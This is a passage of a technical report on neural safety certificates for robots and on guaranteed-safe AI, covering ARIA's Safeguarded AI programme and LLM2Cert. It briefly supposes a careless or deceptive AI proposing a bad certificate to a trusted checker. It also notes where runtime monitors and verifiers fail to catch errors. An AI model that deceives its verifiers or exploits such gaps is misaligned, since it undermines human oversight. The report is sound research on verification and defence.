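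The main improvement in GCBF+ is how it labels training states. The lab's previous version trained the barrier to count collision-free states as safe, even when two drones were flying at each other too fast for their motors to prevent a crash. GCBF+ runs the current controller forward, for 32 steps in most of the tests, and labels a state safe only if no collision follows. When the researchers looked only four steps ahead, more agents collided.

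The GCBF+ networks were trained on 8 agents and 8 obstacles, which took about three hours, and tested on up to 1,024 agents. With 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98 per cent of agents reached their goals without a collision in two models with linear dynamics. On harder, nonlinear models, the success rate was above 55 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous version. Crowding also caused deadlocks. Nearly all agents trained by a competing reinforcement-learning method reached their goals, but more of them collided than with GCBF+, while more GCBF+ agents avoided collisions but got stuck.

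In hardware tests, eight palm-sized Crazyflie drones exchanged positions without colliding. The drones also flew among static and moving obstacles and docked on a moving target.

### Hardware tests by other groups

Distance to an obstacle is a poor measure of safety for a robot that cannot stop instantly. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes, for every state, the worst constraint violation that even the best possible control cannot avoid. In this report's sign convention, that value is at most zero exactly where some control can keep the system safe forever, so it is the ideal barrier function. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) trains a network to approximate it.

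Their method relies on the action entering the dynamics linearly. At almost every state, an optimal action then lies at a corner of the allowed range, such as full throttle with full left steering. The researchers search a tree of future corner actions and use the best sequence found to label a state. With M corners and K steps there are Mᴷ sequences, so for larger problems they keep only the most promising ones at each step. Missing the best sequence errs toward caution, because it makes a state look less safe than it is. The network adds only a non-negative amount to the constraint function, so it can never count a state already in collision as safe.

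The tests covered 15 simulated systems with 2 to 13 state variables. To estimate the network's error rate, each system was simulated from many states that the network classified as safe. On every system, no more than about 1.2 per cent of these runs broke a constraint on average. Without the tree-search labels, 76 per cent of the runs for a landing rocket broke a constraint.

On hardware, the barrier filtered the commands of a wheeled robot whose planner ignored pedestrians. The barrier used five variables to describe the relative motion of robot and pedestrian. In ten trials, one or two people deliberately walked into the robot's path, and it avoided them every time. Ten trials are not many, since a robot that collided in a quarter of such encounters would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing all ten without a collision. In the trial the researchers plotted, h rose slightly above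 zero because the tyres slipped and the perception system was noisy and late. The robot still had some clearance because training had used radii a few centimetres larger than the real ones.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written distance formula as the barrier, and the network instead learns during flight how wind changes the dynamics. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses recent errors to estimate how far off the network may be, and the filter allows for this. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, and was required to stay at least one metre from the centre of each.

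With the neural network, the drone broke the one-metre limit for 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of the flight time, depending on how the researchers trained the network. In the worst configuration, it came about 12 centimetres too close on average. With two older adaptive methods, it broke the limit about 53 per cent of the time. With a robust filter and no network, it did so only 0.06 per cent of the time, but it stayed an average of 27 centimetres outside the limit, compared with 12 to 18 with the network. The researchers' 90 per cent confidence level applies to the wind estimate at one moment, so it does not mean a 90 per cent chance of a safe flight.

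| Task | Source | States or agents | What the network learned | Check over every state | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a beacon with Lidar | Dawson and colleagues, survey | 3 states | Barrier and Lyapunov functions | None reported | Simulation and robot |
| Follow a path by car | Dawson and colleagues, 2021 | 7 states | Control Lyapunov function | No; small violations remained | Simulation |
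| Fly or drive as a team | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 1,024 agents; 8 drones swapping places | Barrier and controller | No | Simulation and drones |
| Avoid pedestrians | Derajić and colleagues | 5 states; up to 13 in simulation | Barrier | No; simulated runs from sampled states | Simulation and robot |
| Fly past obstacles in wind | Pan and colleagues | 6 states | Effect of the wind | No; statistical margin | Simulation and drone |

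### What breaks the guarantee in practice

A filter that uses a wrong state estimate enforces the inequality at the wrong state. In the earlier system x' = x³ + u with the barrier h = x² − 0.81, a sensor might read 0.85 when the true state is 0.9. The filter then allows actions up to −0.563, although any action above −0.729 lets the state cross the boundary. If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 0.05, the filter can require the inequality at every state within 0.05 of the reading, which lowers the limit to −0.729. Dawson and colleagues describe a general version of this remedy in their survey, but they knew of nobody who had trained a barrier to satisfy the stricter inequality.

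The remedy for wrong dynamics depends on what the engineer knows about the error. If the error is an unknown force with a known bound, a contraction metric can limit the tracking error. If the unknown is a quantity such as mass or friction that enters the equations linearly, training on its extreme values covers the values in between, as with the car's path. Otherwise the robot has to learn the error from data, as the drone in the wind did. The survey also reports a simulated walking robot with 14 state variables that adapted this way after researchers changed the mass and inertia of its limbs.

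Weak motors can leave the filter with no acceptable action. Engineers can include the motor limits in the quadratic program during training and penalise every state where it has no solution, or they can use look-ahead labels as in GCBF+. Many also let the filter violate its inequality at run time, with a penalty on the size of the violation, so that it always returns some action. The guarantee does not hold when the inequality is violated.

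The Lidar robot escaped deadlock between safety and progress by switching modes. The 2021 paper by Dawson and colleagues instead merges the safety and progress certificates into one function, V. This function is at most a constant c on safe states, is above c on unsafe ones, and decreases towards the goal. A single inequality covers both safety and progress, so the two cannot conflict, but such a function is harder to find. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting controller stayed safe in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for the better of two predictive controllers.

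An obstacle that appears after deployment invalidates any certificate that depends on a fixed map. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, keep the old certificate and controller everywhere except in a box around the new obstacle. Inside the box they proceed in stages:

1. They keep the controller and recompute only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so this is a linear program.
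2. If no solution exists, they adjust the controller as well.
3. If that also fails, they retrain both networks, but only inside the box.

Checking the conditions on a grid, with margins for slope, proves that they hold inside the box. A further check ensures that the certificate is at or below zero when a trajectory enters or leaves the box.

Lv and colleagues introduced five obstacles in turn in each of four simulated benchmarks, and the repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Retraining from scratch finished within its two-hour limit in only three cases. The reported 17.3-fold speed-up of repair over retraining is the average for those three, which had individual speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. The first repair on each benchmark took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and most later ones took less than 90 seconds. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 per cent below that of the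 original controller, though some loss is unavoidable when a system has to make detours.

The system has no guarantee near the new obstacle until the repair is complete, so a real robot would have to stop or keep away. The method therefore suits lasting changes, such as a rockfall in a mine, better than brief ones, such as a passing pedestrian.

### Runtime monitors

A monitor lets engineers use an unverified certificate. While the robot runs, the monitor computes how fast V or h is changing and checks whether that rate satisfies the certificate's inequality. If it doesn't, the robot enters a fail-safe mode, such as braking. The monitor checks only the states the robot visits, so it needs very little computation and works for networks of any size.

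But a monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, when there may be no safe action left. In the system x' = x³ + u with u = −x and V = x², suppose a gust pushes the state from 0.95 to 1.05. The monitor immediately detects that V is rising, but just holding the state at 1.05 takes an action of about −1.16, so a motor limited to 1.1 cannot bring it back. The protection a monitor gives therefore depends on its fail-safe mode, which for a drone in mid-air cannot be simply stopping the motors.

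A monitor that tracks only the rate of change also can't detect some errors. If the trained h is below zero at an unsafe state, the inequality can hold until the collision. A wrong state estimate can similarly hide a violation.

### Comparison with predictive control and reachability

According to the survey, controllers based on certificates can run at least ten times as often as robust predictive control. Predictive control has to compute over a whole stretch of the future at every step, while a certificate-based controller only has to satisfy an inequality at the current state. The heavy computation happens during training, before the robot is deployed.

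Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, argue that filters of this kind are short-sighted, because an action can satisfy the inequality now and still lead to a state where no action does. A valid control barrier function rules this out by definition, but hand-written and learned candidates often don't meet that definition. Chauhan and Garg penalise violations over six predicted steps during training, so that the trained network can choose actions without any optimisation. In simulation, the network took about 5 microseconds per step, while predictive control took 2.8 to 9.3 milliseconds. Their safety rates were similar, at 95 to 100 per cent for the network and 94 to 99 per cent for predictive control. However, the network acts without a filter, so nothing corrects its mistakes while the robot is running.

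Predictive control also depends on its forecast. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, each predictive controller assumed that its neighbours would keep their current velocity. Nearly all agents under predictive control reached their goals, but more collided than with GCBF+. A hand-written barrier with a cautious setting was about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents reached their goals.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is in principle the least conservative of these methods, because it finds the largest possible safe set. Its standard solvers work on a grid of states, so they only handle models with few variables. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, adds that the computation is too slow to repeat whenever a robot sees new surroundings. Learned approximations are fast enough but miss some of the safe set. On the 13-state quadrotor,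 about 10 per cent of the states that VertexCBF rejected were safe in simulation.

Derajić combines the methods by using a learned reachability function as a condition on the last state of a predictive controller's plan. This lets the controller avoid states from which a crash is inevitable, even when it plans only a few steps ahead. In simulations and in tests on ground and aerial robots, the learned functions prevented collisions better than geometric and hand-designed rules did, especially when the planning horizon was short or the obstacles were moving.

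## What can neural certificates contribute to guaranteed-safe AI?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which an AI system must have a quantitative safety guarantee before anyone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines these approaches by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The paper argues that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for highly capable systems, because testers can miss critical failures.

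Control engineers already work with all three parts:

| Part | Formal definition | In control | In the example x' = x³ + u with u = −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | For each state and action, a set of possible probability distributions over what happens next | The dynamics, with bounds on any disturbance | x' = x³ + u |
| Safety specification | A score from 0 to 1 for each policy in each world model | An unsafe set; the score is 1 if no trajectory enters it | A state that starts within 0.9 of zero stays within 0.95 |
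| Verifier | An algorithm that computes or estimates the score | A certificate and a program that checks it | h = x² − 0.81 and a proof of its inequality |

The paper describes writing safety specifications as routine in controller design, and one example it gives is the requirement that a controlled system stay in a safe region. It cites research on generating certificates but never names Lyapunov or barrier functions. One of its authors, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, works on both, and his group built Fossil 2.0, one of the tools in the Hyperlyve comparison. A funding plan from the same year, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), makes the connection explicit. It lists barrier certificates and contraction metrics among the proofs that an AI system might submit, and cites the survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan.

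Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. A certificate that holds at every state reaches level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. Simulated runs from random starting points, the main evidence for GCBF+, belong at about level 3, so most of the robots in the previous section would not have a strong guarantee. The paper puts hand-built world models at level 4 or 5 out of 5, which seems generous because level 4 requires a formal proof that the model follows from the laws of physics, and engineers rarely have such a proof for something like tyre friction.

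### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

The main attraction of certificates for AI safety is that nobody has to trust whatever proposed them. A careless or even deceptive AI can propose a bad certificate, but a sound checker will reject it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people don't need to understand the AI system or the proof, only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. People must also trust the equations and the specification they give it.

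*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. For each problem, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the system has a control input, another for the controller. The software turns the certificate's conditions into separate statements and tests them on sample states. It then sends most of them to SMT solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds each. Any counterexample goes back to the language model, which can propose up to five times. If the solvers cannot settle a statement, a second agent tries to prove it in Lean, whose small core program checks every step. This agent cannot change the statement, and an audit rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms.

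One of the test problems is the system

x₁' = x₂ + u₁, x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2), using actions between −1 and 1. The language model proposed u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and, in this report's sign convention, the barrier h = x₁² + x₂² − 1. SMT solvers proved that the actions stay within their limits and that h has the right sign on the starting and unsafe sets. They could not prove that h falls everywhere on the circle h = 0. Two of the four solvers cannot handle the cosine, a third needs a bounded region, and the fourth ran out of time.

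Lean accepted the agent's third attempt at a proof, which is short enough to follow by hand. On the circle,

h' = −2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ − 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² and x₂² are both at most 1, so the first two terms add up to at most −(x₁² + x₂²) = −1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 1/2, so the third term is at most 0.7, and the last term is never positive. Therefore h' ≤ −0.3, and no trajectory can leave the disc.

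LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 problems in about two and a half hours. Cao and colleagues also gave the 81 certificates to the SMT solvers alone, with 15 minutes per statement. The solvers proved only 59, and the other 22 all came from systems with non-polynomial terms such as cosines. In the full run, however, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 statements, so most of the evidence depends on large solver programs rather than on Lean's small core. Some solvers can write out their proofs for a simpler program to check, and Dalrymple lists two formats for this.

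LLM2Cert's certificates are formulas, so it competes with neural certificates as well as being an example of the same principle. On the 51 problems that at least one of five older tools could handle, LLM2Cert verified 40. The older tools together verified 19, including two that LLM2Cert did not. Fossil 2.0, which trains neural networks, verified 8 of the 49 problems it could handle, while LLM2Cert verified 38 of them.

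The comparison did not include Hyperlyve or the two-stage method that uses α,β-CROWN. Enlarging the certified region is a major aim of neural methods, but Cao and colleagues accept any valid certificate and don't try to enlarge its region. LLM2Cert writes its own controllers, whereas Hyperlyve can certify a controller that is already a neural network.

### Chance and repeated tasks

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) extends certificates to many more requirements. Each requirement has a proof rule, a list of conditions such that any function satisfying them proves the requirement. The Lyapunov and barrier conditions are examples. Under another rule, from computer science, a program must eventually halt if some function of its state falls by at least one at every step and cannot go below zero. A neural proof consists of a proof rule and a network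 that satisfies it. Researchers find the network with a learner-verifier loop.

Many systems are subject to chance, and then a certificate can bound the probability of failure. The usual tool is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. Suppose a robot is 3 steps from its goal and a drop lies 10 steps from the goal. Each move takes the robot one step nearer the goal with probability 2/3 and one step farther away with probability 1/3. Let V = 2ᵈ, where d is the distance to the goal. The expected next value is

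(2/3) · 2ᵈ⁻¹ + (1/3) · 2ᵈ⁺¹ = 2ᵈ,

so V does not rise on average. It starts at 8 and would have to reach 1,024 at the drop. A standard inequality limits the probability of that to 8/1,024, or 0.78 per cent. The exact probability is 7/1,023, or 0.68 per cent, so little is lost. The distance itself falls by a third of a step per move on average, which proves that the robot does not wander forever. It therefore reaches its goal with a probability of at least 99.2 per cent.

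Zikelic (2025) calls this kind of requirement reach-avoidance. The system must reach a target set without entering an unsafe one, with at least a given probability from every starting state. Abate describes further rules for tasks that never end. For example, a delivery robot might have to keep returning to its charger and eventually answer every request.

Scale remains the main practical problem. One approach Abate describes replaces the SMT check with a statistical guarantee derived from the training samples. This also works when the system's equations are unknown.

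### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. In Dalrymple's original plan, advanced AI models would help build a "gatekeeper" for other AI systems. Some would help experts write world models and specifications, and others would search for proofs. Training would adjust the controller until a proof succeeded, and the controller would go into use only after that. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to outperform existing operations in that field.

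The larger hope was that countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In Dalrymple's simplified model, such an agreement could be stable if the approach reduced the danger from uncontrolled AI enough within 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the main machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills without a dedicated team. The £18 million set aside for that phase went to the programme's software tools for modelling and proof.

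ARIA later cancelled its planned second call for applications in physical systems and moved the focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available, which made cyber defence more urgent. Dalrymple had also argued in the interview that software projects give faster feedback. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

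Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised programme plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient instead.

The effect on neural certificates is mixed. The cancelled call covered the kind of physical systems that engineers developed Lyapunov and barrier functions for. Yet the 2026 plan calls neural certificates "a promising alternative" where a proof by formula may be impractical, as with a neural network controlling a power grid or a complex program with many parts running at once. Ammann wants the programme's software to store certificates alongside the models they certify and to feed counterexamples back into the search, though so far this is a design goal. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists active work by Abate on certifying AI agents and by Mirco Giacobbe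 of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates.

### World models, harm and general agents

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough by saying that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

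That figure falls quickly. For a controller that acts 100 times a second, an ε of 1 in 10,000 leaves a guarantee of only 37 per cent after 100 seconds. Keeping it at 99 per cent for an hour requires an ε of about 1 in 36 million. Engineers could estimate a rate that small only from long operation in unchanging conditions.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of actions at each moment, with a proof that covers all of them. This treats human behaviour like an unknown but bounded disturbance, and it can make a system very cautious. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the model lets any pedestrian step into the road at any time, the car must slow down beside every busy pavement.

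They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to read and audit a model inside an AI system, and the paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict where human behaviour is involved. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

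Writing the specification is a separate problem because harm to people is much harder to define than a collision. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An ordinary unsafe set cannot express this requirement, because it describes states within one run, while the requirement compares two runs. An engineer could track both runs in one combined state, with the same random events in each. The unsafe states would be those where, at the end of a fixed period, someone has come to harm only in the run where the AI acts. But this doubles the number of state variables, and the engineer still has to define harm.

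An appendix to the guaranteed-safe AI paper offers a definition of harm, though only as a starting point. Under this definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Somebody still has to choose the default and assign numbers to the outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn the meaning of such terms and that AI could help draft and criticise specifications. With a learned definition, however, a proof shows only that the network never classifies an outcome as harmful. They warn that a powerful optimiser may find cases where a stand-in for harm differs from real harm, but argue that most other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty because they also need a formal objective.

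A general AI agent poses a further problem because it has no short list of numbers for its state and no known equation of motion. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that uniform performance guarantees fail even in a simplified world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. For any less-than-optimal agent of the type they study, and any permitted shortfall below 100 per cent from the best possible success rate, some sufficiently long series of goals will make the agent exceed it. Small weaknesses multiply over such a series. An agent that is 99 per cent as reliable as the best one on each goal is only 37 per cent as reliable over 100 goals in a row.

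Lu and colleagues instead certify that an agent understands particular steps, such as submitting an online form. They offer it pairs of goals that differ in how often the step must succeed in n attempts. The point where its choice switches reveals the probability P that it assigns to success. If the agent's shortfall on such goals is at most δ, that estimate is wrong by at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

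where P in this formula is the true probability. With n = 50, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.025. But the procedure needs the true probability as an input, and an agent that understands a step can still use it to do harm.

An engineer could give a chatbot something that looks like a barrier function. The state would be the text so far, the dynamics would add the next word, and h would be a trained classifier's harm score. A filter would block any word that pushed h above zero. This would guarantee only that the classifier's score stays at or below zero. It could not guarantee what happens after someone reads the text, because the reader is not part of the dynamics.

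Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to check an agent's output instead of requiring a proof about the agent itself. LLM2Cert, for example, certifies the controller that a language model writes, not the language model. This works when the output has a precise meaning in a world model, as a controller, a computer program or a circuit design can. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust specification for a chatbot's advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether the advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it.
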